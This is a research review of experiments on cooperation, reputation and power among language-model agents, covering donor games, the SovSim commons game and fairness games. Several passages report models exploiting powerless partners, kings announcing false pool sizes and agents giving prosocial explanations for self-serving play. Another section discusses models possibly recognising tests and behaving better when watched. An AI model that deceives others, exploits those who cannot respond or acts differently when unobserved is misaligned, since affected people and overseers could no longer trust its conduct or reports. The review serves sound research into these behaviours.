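Donors may not always know a recipient's past choices. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, cite a classic condition for cooperation, qb > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. If the benefit is five times the cost, donors need to know the record more than a fifth of the time.

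That condition assumes image scoring, in which giving raises a player's score and refusing lowers it, even when the donor refuses a known defector. Other norms excuse such refusals. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 language models to judge donors. Nearly all approved of helping people in good standing and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about refusing people in bad standing. In simulated populations, the norm extracted from Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation when everyone shared one opinion of each player, and almost none when each player formed their own. Pires and colleagues call these individual opinions "private" reputations, but the players' acts were still visible.

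### Hiding a partner's record, an agent's record or the observer

If an experimenter hides the partner's record, the agent can no longer tell whether the partner has helped others. The agent's own choice may still affect its reputation, so a selfish agent may have reason to give. A fall in cooperation would show that the agent had been choosing whom to help based on their records.

Hiding the agent's own record removes the incentive to cooperate, because future partners cannot respond to what the agent does. The agent can still see how its partner has behaved and may reward or punish the partner for it.

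Telling the agent that no one is watching is a broader claim than telling it that its choice won't appear in any player's record, because "no one" also includes the researchers, the developer and anyone who might grade the answer. The researchers' logs can still contain a choice that is missing from every player's record.

Experiments often combine these changes. If no agent has a visible record, each one loses both its information about partners and its reason to build a reputation. Cooperation can stay low even when records are visible, as it did in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues when partners changed every round.

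### Public and private choices

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) varied the agent's own record while keeping its partner's record visible. It tested five small open-weight models on a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are ordinary instruction-tuned models.

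Each prompt described a stranger by their recent moves and a public score from −5 to +5. In half of the 1,000 trials, the prompt told the model that its choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents, and that its own score would rise by 1 if it cooperated and fall by 1 if it defected. In the other half, the prompt said that the choice was anonymous and would not be recorded. The effect of being public is

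E = P(cooperate | public) − P(cooperate | private).

A model that cooperates only for its reputation should have a large positive E. A model with a cooperative disposition should have an E near zero and still cooperate often in private.

E was 0.116 for the reasoning models and 0.039 for the instruction-tuned ones. Jung and colleagues report E only by group, so one reasoning model could have responded strongly and another not at all. With 500 trials in each condition, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the instruction-tuned models may not have responded.

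The reasoning models' 12-point difference is modest, but a selfish model had little reason to care about its score, because the prompt described a single round and did not say what a better score would bring. The public notice also included numbers that a model could mistake for payoffs. If it added them to its points, it would get 4 against a cooperator whichever move it chose, and against a defector it would get 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Cooperating would then never give it fewer points than defecting, so this mistake could explain some of the measured effect.

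The partner's record mattered far more. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff against either partner, so self-interest doesn't explain the difference. The models may have been rewarding good behaviour, or may have learned from text that people with good records deserve cooperation. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the maximum score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners when doing so won't affect the model's reputation. The deviation is small and occurs at only one score, so it needs replication.

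In ten control trials, the models had no information about their partner and chose in private. The reasoning models cooperated in 60 percent of these trials and the instruction-tuned models in 20 percent. Private cooperation with a stranger would be good evidence of a disposition to cooperate, but ten trials are too few to establish one.

### Anonymous groups

Jung and colleagues also placed five copies of the same model in a group. In each of several episodes, every pair played a ten-round match. Agents could see the current match and an unlabelled history of earlier episodes, so they could not recognise a former partner, and they were informed of this in the prompt. In some groups, two of the five agents had instructions to cooperate persistently, forgive occasional defections and not defect at the end. The last column of the table shows how their presence changed cooperation among the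 other agents.

The middle column comes from a separate test of direct reciprocity, in which each model played 30-round matches against fixed strategies. Some strategies were generous, and others were extortionate, meaning they were designed to profit from a partner's cooperation.

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous rather than extortionate partners | Change in other agents' cooperation when two were told to cooperate |
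|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points | +14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 points | +11.8 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 points | +0.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 points | −11.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7 points | −8.9 points |

Except for Gemma, models that favoured generous partners in long matches also cooperated more when their group contained persistent cooperators. This suggests that direct reciprocity explains much of the cooperation in these groups. Anonymity prevented agents from carrying a reputation into the next match, but a partner could still respond to a defection in the current one. Because every group was anonymous, the experiment could not measure the effect of anonymity.

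For at least one model, reciprocity also depended on a reminder about future rounds. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence saying that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total score, Qwen's preference for generous partners rose from 53 to 80 points. Llama's figure barely changed.

### Giving across generations

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied whether populations of language models could develop indirect reciprocity by themselves. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units and played a donor game for 12 rounds. Donors could give away any share of their units, and the recipient received twice that amount. The prompts included an instruction to maximise one's own units but left out the number of rounds.

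Before giving, a donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor. The donor also saw what the player who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After each game, the richest half survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations.

Giving increased substantially in three of Claude's five runs. In those runs, the first generation had given away 50 to 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Claude's success seems to have depended partly on how generous the first generation was, although five runs are too few to locate a threshold. GPT-4o populations became less generous in all five runs, while several Gemini populations improved for a while and then collapsed.

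Vallinder and Hughes also shortened the visible record from three steps to one. Giving then rose less for Claude and not at all for Gemini. But donors could still see a recipient's latest gift, so giving could still improve an agent's reputation. The change mainly removed information about whether the recipient had been responding to someone else's generosity or selfishness.

These populations always played with some record, so the study can't show whether their giving depended on reputation. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation included a plan to give more near the end of the game, the opposite of an endgame effect. The agents never used this plan because they could not tell when the end was near.

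### Taking the gossip away

Zhu and colleagues included a condition without reputation. Nine copies of a model played a donor game with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a stated discount factor of 0.99. In the gossip condition, each recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In the other condition, there were no messages, and the researchers told donors in the prompt that other agents would not observe their actions.

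Some prompts described the game as continuing indefinitely, and others gave a fixed number of rounds. The researchers stopped all games after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | Open-ended, gossip | Open-ended, no gossip | Fixed length, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 0% |
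| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 36% | 96% |

Six of the eight models gave at least 69 percent of the time with gossip and never gave without it. Open-ended wording can't explain the difference, because both conditions used it. Most models also stopped giving when the game had a fixed length, even though gossip continued. These results closely match the strategic view's predictions.

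But the prompts told every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. As in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, the results therefore show what models can work out under that instruction, not what they would do without it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely than chat models, but the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 fit this less well because they behaved almost identically.

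Removing gossip also removed praise and criticism from the prompts, and that language might encourage giving even if it doesn't affect reputation. Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler system in which recipients sent only a 0 or a 1. Cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which number was positive, and even then several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. The content of the messages therefore mattered, perhaps because it helped agents agree on how to treat defectors.

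GPT-4o mini is the main exception. It often gave when it could not benefit from reputation, despite instructions to be selfish. In a related prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and no gossip, it cooperated 91 percent of the time. A cooperative disposition could explain this rate, but not why the model cooperated only 36 percent of the time in the donor game, where cooperating had the same cost and benefit. The model may also have misunderstood the incentives.

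### What monitoring changed in a debate

Researchers have also used debates, instead of these games, to test the effect of being watched. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among agents based on GPT-5.2, 20 in each of five conditions. In each debate, four agents discussed for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence is conscious. The conditions differed only in the notice about observers.

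Covas and Hidalgo Toledo used vocabulary as their outcome. They divided the number of different words by the total number of words and measured how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

| What the notice told the agents | Average rise in the ratio | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| You are being monitored and evaluated, with no institution named | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
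| An automated AI system is monitoring you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

The only statistically significant difference in vocabulary was between the top and bottom rows. Vocabulary did not differ significantly between monitoring by researchers and no monitoring, or between monitoring by people and monitoring by an AI system. Messages were significantly longer when the agents had an audience, but only by about 3 percent.

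Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report that two runs of four conditions produced averages within half a percentage point of each other. This is surprisingly close, because the debates varied enough that two independent runs of 20 would typically differ by one or two points. The agreement adds little confidence without further replication.

The experiment measured language register, the style and formality of what agents wrote. No agent had to give anything up for another, so the results can't show whether monitoring affects cooperation that requires a sacrifice. They suggest only that a notice about observers can alter a model's output. Such a notice could change how formally a model writes without changing its choices in a donor game, or the reverse.

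### Why a notice of privacy is weak evidence

A model may doubt the statement "you are not observed" in a prompt, just as it may doubt a promise that players will never meet again. The statement is false if it covers the researchers. Real private choices also rarely come with an announcement that nobody is watching, so a model trained on text about behavioural experiments may recognise the wording and infer that the prompt is a test.

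Even a slight suspicion could matter. Suppose that a model behaves as though a good grade for cooperation were worth v points, and that it assigns probability r to being graded. Cooperating with a cooperator loses it 2 points when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation is then worthwhile if

rv > 2.

If v is 20, a suspicion above 10 percent is enough. Such a model could cooperate in both the public and private conditions and so appear to have a cooperative disposition.

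Recognising a test could also bias the result in the other direction. A model that takes the prompt for a game-theory exercise may defect in both conditions because that is the textbook answer. One that guesses the purpose of the comparison may cooperate less in private because it thinks the researchers expect this. For models trained to behave well under evaluation, the greater risk is probably that they cooperate more in the test than they otherwise would. If this happens, a small difference between public and private choices overstates how much cooperation would continue when nobody is watching.

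Neither Jung and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report whether their models believed the notices. Researchers could look for mentions of a test in the models' reasoning, or ask a separate copy of the model what it thinks the prompt is for. Both checks are inconclusive, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and asking about the prompt's purpose may make the copy suspicious.

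### Building anonymity into the environment

A stronger experiment would let agents discover from the environment that nobody can trace their choices. In a donor game, pairs could meet at either of two sites, only one of which has a ledger that adds the donor's choice to the donor's public record. The prompt would use neutral names for both sites and leave out any mention of privacy or observers. An agent could work out that only one site affects reputations by comparing the choices it has seen with those that later appear in players' records.

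Giving would take the same amount from the giver and bring the recipient the same benefit at both sites. A selfish agent should learn to give only where the ledger records it, if a good reputation is valuable in future rounds, while an agent with a cooperative disposition should give at both sites. Researchers could also show or hide the recipient's record, independently of whether the ledger records the giving, to separate the wish to reward a good partner from the wish to gain a good reputation.

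The experiment would also need evidence that agents understood the difference between the sites. One way to get it is to sometimes let agents pay to choose the site. An agent that pays to use the ledger before giving, or to avoid it before refusing, has probably understood what the ledger does. If an agent never distinguishes between the sites, it may be equally generous at both only because it hasn't noticed the difference.

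This design would not convince a suspicious model that the researchers can't see it. Placing the choice inside a longer task, such as allocating shared computing time, might make the test harder to recognise. Reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch largely avoid the problem, because they have not read about experiments and the experimenter controls their whole reward. But as with the last-round marker, they would have to learn in a separate task what a missing ledger means before a frozen test.

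## Cooperation after one agent gains power over the others

A partner may know what an agent did and still be unable to respond. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects loses future payoffs only because its partner responds. If the partner has to cooperate in every round and the game continues after each round with probability δ, the agent expects 5/(1 − δ) from always defecting and 3/(1 − δ) from always cooperating. Defection therefore earns more however long the game is likely to last.

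Being able to leave would protect a partner that cannot retaliate. If the partner leaves after one betrayal and the agent earns nothing afterwards, defecting brings 5 points in total. Cooperating brings 3/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when δ ≥ 0.4. An experimenter who wants to remove the incentive to cooperate must therefore prevent both retaliation and exit. Some arguments about far more capable systems put people in this position.

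An agent can also exploit a partner that has the same moves available. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of planning agents that gave some weight to each other's payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the weights were very unequal, the agent that gave less weight to its partner's payoffs exploited the other.

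### Bosses and kings in the laboratory

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, gave one person power over three others in games that people played only once. In their common-pool game, four people shared 120 dollars. Each could extract up to 30 dollars, in steps of 3, but kept only a third of what they extracted. The group split the rest equally, so a person who extracted z earned

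z/3 + (dollars left in the pool)/4.

Extracting an extra dollar brings the taker 33 cents and reduces everyone's share of the pool by 25 cents. The taker gains a net of about 8 cents, and the other three lose 75 cents between them.

In the equal version, all four people chose at once. In another version, three "workers" chose first, then a "boss" saw their choices and chose under the same 30-dollar limit. In a third version, a "king" also chose last, after three "peasants," but could take everything they had left. Nobody could respond to the king's choice. A double-blind payment procedure kept the choices anonymous.

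Adding a boss made no significant difference to how much stayed in the common pool, while adding a king lowered it sharply. Part of the drop came from the peasants, who left significantly less than people in the equal version. Each peasant still left an average of $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken.

Kings appear to have taken about $48 on average. Cox and colleagues report $18.16, but their graph plots a king's choice as $30 minus the amount extracted, so that figure seems to be the amount taken beyond the first $30. If so, the peasants left about $70 and the kings left about $22 of it. This cost the average king $1.84 and gave the three peasants about $16.55 in total. The average may combine kings who took everything with kings who took little.

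In a public-goods version, the peasants instead started with $10 each and could contribute to a fund that tripled the money. The possible earnings were the same as in the common-pool version. The peasants' contributions averaged $15.84 each after tripling, not significantly more than they had left in the common pool. Yet the kings took only $0.63 on average.

A purely selfish king would have emptied both the fund and the pool. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, because the peasants had given the money in the fund but had only refrained from taking the money in the pool. Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, likewise conclude that reciprocity can explain the result but a fixed concern for others cannot. This explanation fits less well with the 2011 finding that the amount first movers had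 left did not significantly predict what bosses and kings did once the analysis took the version of the game into account.

How much restraint people showed when they had power depended on where the money came from. An AI agent might spare its partners in one version and exploit them in the other, so a test of how agents use power should include both.

### SovSim

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) adapted the common-pool game for language models in a simulation called SovSim. Four copies of one model play for up to 12 months, and every prompt gives the number of months remaining. The payoff formula is the one above. Whatever remains in the pool doubles before the next month, up to the original 120 dollars. If less than 12 dollars remains, the pool collapses permanently.

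Borah kept the equal, boss and king conditions and added one in which the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. The king knows the true amount and can misreport it.

Suppose each peasant takes 15 dollars, which leaves 75. A king who takes all 75 earns 25 dollars, and the game ends. A king who takes 15 earns 20 dollars, with 5 from the extraction and 15 from a quarter of the remaining 60. Those 60 dollars then double, which refills the pool. The table compares three plans, assuming the peasants continue to take 15 each.

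| King's plan | King's total | Each peasant's total |
|---|---|---|
| Take all 75 in the first month | $25 | $5 |
| Take 15 every month | $240 | $240 |
| Take 15 for 11 months, then all 75 | $245 | $225 |

A selfish king that plans ahead should therefore wait until the last month to empty the pool. Before then, each dollar taken after the pool is down to $60 earns the king about 8 cents and shrinks the next month's pool by $2. In the last month, there is no next pool to protect, and emptying the current one earns the king an extra $5 but costs the peasants $45 in total. Even an agent that valued the peasants' earnings at an eighth of its own would therefore not empty it.

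The peasants also have more power than their name suggests. If they take 90 dollars between them, the king can get no more than 30. They can also exploit the king's patience by taking 60 dollars together in the first month. If the king then takes nothing, it earns 15 dollars and the pool stays full, while taking the rest would earn it 20 dollars once. Restraint before month 12 is therefore weak evidence that the king cares about others, because the king can also benefit from it through the pool's growth and the peasants' possible reaction.

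### Survival by model

The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 months, with five runs for each model in each condition. The last column gives the average number of months the pool lasted under an ordinary king.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who can misreport | Months under a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 12.0 |
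| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 11.4 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

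Ten of the eleven models kept the pool going in every run when the agents were equals, but only GPT-4o and Gemini always did so when one agent was king. GPT-5 succeeded in all five runs with equal agents and in none with a king.

With five runs, the difference between 60 and 40 percent is a single run. The runs also carry less information than five independent trials would, because Borah set the randomness of the models' answers to zero, and several models produced nearly identical results each time. In a check with more randomness, GPT-4o's pool survived under a king in four runs out of five at the two highest randomness settings, and GPT-4o-mini's never survived. The difference between those two models is therefore probably real, but small differences elsewhere in the table may not be.

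The words "king" and "peasant" might have prompted models to act out a familiar story. Borah tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral labels instead, and the results hardly changed. This is evidence against the sceptical view that the models' play depends on the wording, at least for this change and these two models.

### Why the pool collapsed early

A king that was good at exploiting the peasants would have kept the pool alive, even though early collapse looks like exploitation. In one run with GPT-4o-mini, the peasants left $78 in the pool, and the king took $72 and earned $25.50. It could have taken $18 and earned $21 that month, and the same again in every later month when the peasants left $78.

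When asked directly, the model seemed able to identify sustainable extraction, answering all 50 questions about it correctly in a separate test. All six models that took a test on planning chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92 percent of the time. During play, however, GPT-4o-mini's king compared only the payoffs for the current month. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its payoff formula covers only "this month". The prompts printed in the paper also explain the doubling but leave out the 12-dollar collapse threshold, so a king who left 6 dollars could have expected the pool to recover.

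In other groups, the peasants caused much of the damage. Borah mainly blames the king, but an appendix lists pre-emptive taking by peasants as the most common failure in GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini groups. Several peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left. If so, a peasant would earn 5 dollars by taking 15 and 10 dollars by taking 30. o4-mini's peasants took an average of 27 dollars each in the first month. That left 39 dollars in the pool, so it would have shrunk even if the king had taken nothing.

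The peasants' fear was reasonable if they expected a king like GPT-4o-mini, but mistaken if they expected a selfish king who could plan. Borah reports a correlation of −0.93 across six models between the share the king took of what the peasants left and the length of survival, as evidence that the king was responsible. This correlation doesn't establish who was to blame, because when the peasants leave little, even a modest amount taken by the king is a large share of it.

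A shared pool can also survive while one agent exploits the others. GPT-5's pool lasted all 12 months under a boss, who took about $30 a month while each worker took about $9. At those rates the boss earned $25.75 a month and each worker earned $18.75, and the $63 left was enough to refill the pool. The workers had taken less to accommodate the boss's demands. In this condition, the limit on extraction kept the pool full more than any restraint by the boss did.

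### Kings who waited

GPT-4o's king behaved much as a selfish planner would, taking about 15 dollars in month 11 and about 75 in month 12. In a run where the pool survived, o3's king also took little early on and a large share at the end. The pool survived in only two of five runs.

The written reasoning changed along with the amounts. In month 11, a GPT-4o king wrote that it was showing restraint to keep the pool sustainable in the long term. In month 12, it wrote that it no longer needed to consider sustainability and that its goal was to maximise its payoff. In every last-month explanation that Borah examined from GPT-4o's kings and peasants, the agent said it switched because there would be no future growth.

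Two human annotators rated about 90 percent of the sampled explanations from GPT-4o's kings as prosocial, meaning that the explanations considered other people's welfare or the joint outcome. They rated 80 percent of the explanations from GPT-5's bosses the same way, although those bosses took about twice an equal share. An agent can write about fairness and the common good while following a self-serving plan, so its behaviour in the last month is better evidence than its explanations.

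This endgame effect also occurs when agents have equal power, though a king can take more at the end. Equal groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents earned exactly 920 dollars in every run, which is what four agents earn by taking 15 each for 11 months and 30 each in the twelfth.

Borah concludes that GPT-4o is the closest of six models to human kings, because it took an average of $17.40 in the first month and people took $18.16. If people actually took about $48, this conclusion is wrong, and GPT-4o was far more restrained in its first month than people were. The comparison also matches the first of GPT-4o's 12 months with a game that people played only once. Month 12 is a better match, because neither GPT-4o in that month nor a human king had any later rounds to consider. GPT-4o took $75 in month 12, which is more than half above that $48, though its peasants had probably left somewhat more to take.

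### Control over information

A king who can misreport the size of the pool has a second advantage. Across the six models Borah analysed, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 months. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama did so every time. Most kings understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less. GPT-4o-mini overstated it, once announcing 150 dollars when the maximum was 120.

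The instructions made false announcements likely by telling the king that the announcement did not need to match the true value. They also warned the peasants that it might be false. A false report can serve the group, so the king's later extraction is a better sign of exploitation than the lie. For example, an o3 king announced 80 dollars when the pool held 120, then took nothing because preserving the pool was worth more in later months.

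In a combined analysis of six models, the pool did not last a significantly shorter time under a misreporting king than under an ordinary king. However, the misreporting king's average share of the remainder was about 9 percentage points higher, and earnings were more unequal.

In bargaining, information removes an incentive for moderation. Suppose that a seller's cost is 40 dollars and that the most a buyer will pay is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100. A seller who can name one price, p, and does not know the buyer's limit expects

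(p − 40)(100 − p)/60.

A seller who doesn't know each buyer's limit does best to charge $70, which yields an expected profit of $15 because half of all buyers refuse. A seller who knows the limits can charge each buyer just under theirs and earn almost $30 on average. This seller no longer needs to moderate its price to avoid losing the sale, so any surplus it still leaves to the buyer is better evidence that it cares about the buyer, provided that they will not deal again.

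*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a bargaining test of this kind among its 15 simulated risks. One agent knows the other's constraints and can use them to set its opening offer and take as much of the surplus as possible. Another test gives one member of a cooperating team private information, which it can withhold or distort to raise its own payoff. Huang and colleagues report that, across their tests of strategic exploitation, warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop agents from exploiting others when doing so still raised their payoff and nothing in the environment prevented it.

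They also study a game in which several agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time and can gain an advantage during play by paying a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. In some cases two agents gave each other priority and delayed the rest. This is closer to a change in power than SovSim is, but buying priority is part of the rules, so the agents never have to adjust to an unexpected advantage.

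### Shifting power midway

A more direct experiment would train agents as equals, give one of them power partway through a game, and compare its behaviour before and after. Neither Borah nor Cox and colleagues ran this experiment. SovSim's roles stay fixed for the whole run, and each laboratory participant played once.

SovSim uses the same model weights for the equal groups and the kings, but its kings have no earlier history with their peasants as equals. Reinforcement-learning agents would suit the experiment better, because the researchers would know which incentives had trained them. In Gathering, such agents could temporarily control the apples by removing a rival, but they had that option from the start of training.

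A modified common-pool game would isolate the effect of power. The pool would return to 120 dollars every month no matter how much the agents took, so taking less would no longer make the next month's pool larger. After each month, the game would continue with a fixed probability, so the agents would not know which month was the last.

When four equal agents can each take up to $30, full cooperation means taking nothing, and each agent earns $30. If one agent takes $30 while the others take nothing, it earns $32.50. If all four take $30, each earns $10. Against partners who play Grim, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when the continuation probability is at least 2.5/22.5, or about 0.11. At 0.9, the threat of retaliation gives a selfish agent ample reason to cooperate.

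The experimenter would then freeze the agents' weights, permanently remove one agent's limit and permanently reduce the others' limits to zero. If the favoured agent takes everything, it earns 40 dollars a month and its partners earn nothing. If it takes nothing, every agent earns 30 dollars. The partners cannot retaliate or leave. If the favoured agent's cooperation was strategic, it should take everything as soon as it understands the new limits. If it has a cooperative disposition, it should behave much as it did before, even though it would earn 10 dollars a month less than by taking everything.

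A control group would show whether a larger limit alone changes behaviour. In this group, the experimenter would remove the favoured agent's limit but leave the others free to take 30 dollars each before it moves. If they punish a grab this way, the favoured agent earns 40 dollars once and then at most 10 a month. A strategic agent should keep cooperating in the control group and stop in the group where its partners are powerless. An agent that takes everything in both groups may only be reacting to the removal of the limit.

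The agent also has to understand the limits without having learned in training that power over others increases its reward. It could learn what the limits mean in a solitary harvesting task, as with the last-round marker. As in other frozen tests, the agent's first choice after the shift is the most informative.

A language model might also hold back simply because its input contains many months in which it took nothing, and it is continuing the pattern. Researchers could give another copy of the model the same power from the first month, with no earlier record. If that copy takes everything while the one with a cooperative history holds back, the history explains the difference. The researchers would then have to find out whether the model was repaying its partners for their cooperation or just continuing its own pattern, for example by varying the partners' past behaviour while keeping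 the model's own record the same.

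## Separating strategic from intrinsic fairness

A king whose peasants can neither retaliate nor leave decides alone what everyone gets. Economists study this kind of one-sided power with two simpler games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split, say, 100 tokens, and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. In the dictator game, the recipient must accept whatever split the other player chooses.

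A selfish proposer has reason to make a decent offer in the ultimatum game, because the responder may reject a stingy one. It has no such reason in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer. If an agent offers 40 tokens in the ultimatum game and gives 15 in the dictator game, the difference of 25 is an estimate of its strategic fairness, the part of the offer that depends on the threat of rejection. The 15 may reflect intrinsic fairness, a willingness to share without that threat. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) points out that giving in a dictator game suggests a motive besides self-interest only if the giver understands that the game is played once.

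### What the difference measures

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model of fairness in 1999 that makes this reasoning exact. It is the formula that Hughes and colleagues built into the rewards of their learning agents, with a weight α on having less than the other player and a weight β on having more. A responder who accepts s tokens out of 100, where s is below 50, ends up 100 − 2s tokens behind the proposer. Accepting is therefore worth

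s − α(100 − 2s),

and rejecting is worth zero. The responder accepts if s is at least 100α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1, the responder rejects anything below one third of the tokens. A selfish proposer who knows this offers one third in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game, so its whole offer was strategic.

A dictator who gives away one token loses 1 and narrows the difference between the players by 2, which is worth 2β. A dictator with β above 0.5 therefore gives half, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. A proposer with β = 0.6 shares equally in both games. One with β = 0.3 behaves exactly like the selfish proposer, because its dislike of being ahead is too weak to outweigh the lost tokens. An experimenter can detect a weaker dislike by multiplying the gifts. If the recipient gets three tokens for each one given, a dictator should start sharing once β exceeds 0.25.

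People's gifts fit this pattern fairly well. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of experiments on people, reports that gifts cluster at zero and at half the total. The average can therefore mislead, because if half of the dictators give nothing and the others give 50 tokens, the average is 25, an amount nobody gave. The same could happen with repeated answers from one language model.

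An ultimatum offer says little on its own, even if it is an equal split. Suppose a selfish proposer thinks that the responder's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 tokens. An offer of s then has a probability of s/50 of being acceptable, and the proposer expects

(100 − s)s/50,

which is highest at s = 50. A selfish but uncertain proposer should offer half. Researchers therefore need to ask proposers what they think responders will accept. Capraro and colleagues cite studies in which people typically offered more than they believed was necessary, which suggests that some of their generosity was not strategic.

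The experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand, described earlier, shows why both games are needed. People who had come from games that favoured cooperation offered only slightly more than the others to a partner who could refuse, but gave more than twice as much in the dictator game.

### Offers by language models

Affonso's study of 25 models, discussed above, included both games, with 100 tokens to divide. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent, close to the human average of about 40 percent across 37 studies. OpenAI's newest models offered less. For the dictator game, Affonso says people typically give 20 to 30 percent but does not report what any model gave, so we cannot tell from the paper how much of the Anthropic models' fairness was strategic. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the difference between each model's offers in the two games.

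That calculation would have to account for repeated play. Affonso ran most games for ten rounds and does not list the fairness games among the exceptions. A responder in a repeated ultimatum game can reject an early offer to get better ones later, so even a selfish proposer has more reason to be generous.

The Nash demand game raises a similar problem. Both players demand a share of a total at the same time, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. Anthropic's models demanded only 32 to 41 percent. These low demands may reflect generosity toward the other player or a strategy to reduce the risk of getting nothing.

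*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tested the same models in several roles and asked for their beliefs, which allows a closer comparison. In its ultimatum game, the proposer chose between an equal split of 100 points and an unequal one, which ranged from 60–40 to 85–15 over six versions. If the responder rejected the unequal split, both got 10 points. Each point was worth a hypothetical 50 cents.

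The study had no dictator game, but it included two choices to which the partner could not respond: whether to share the returns in a trust game, and whether to cooperate in a sequential prisoner's dilemma after seeing the first player's move. Unlike in a dictator game, a player who shares or cooperates may be repaying a favour, but fear of punishment plays no part in either choice.

| Agent | Proposed an equal split | Accepted an unequal split | Shared after a partner invested | Cooperated after a partner cooperated |
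|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 91% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-4o trained to be "rational" | 100% | 56% | 55% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained to be "moral" | 100% | 49% | 88% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved selfishly in every role. They almost never proposed an equal split, and they had no strategic reason to, because they estimated that more than 90 percent of responders would accept an unequal one.

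GPT-4o shared almost every time, with or without a threat. The researchers suspect that it was following a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible, although its behavior resembles intrinsic fairness. People shared more often when they gave up less by doing so, but GPT-4o's sharing rate hardly changed with the payoffs. GPT-4o was also limited to 20 characters per answer, which left it no room to reason.

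### How much the wording matters

Some of GPT-4o's choices depended heavily on the instructions. When its partner had just defected, GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time with the original instructions for people, but 2 percent of the time with instructions adapted for a language model. Its offers in the ultimatum game hardly changed. It proposed an equal split 100 percent of the time with the original instructions and 96 percent with the adapted ones.

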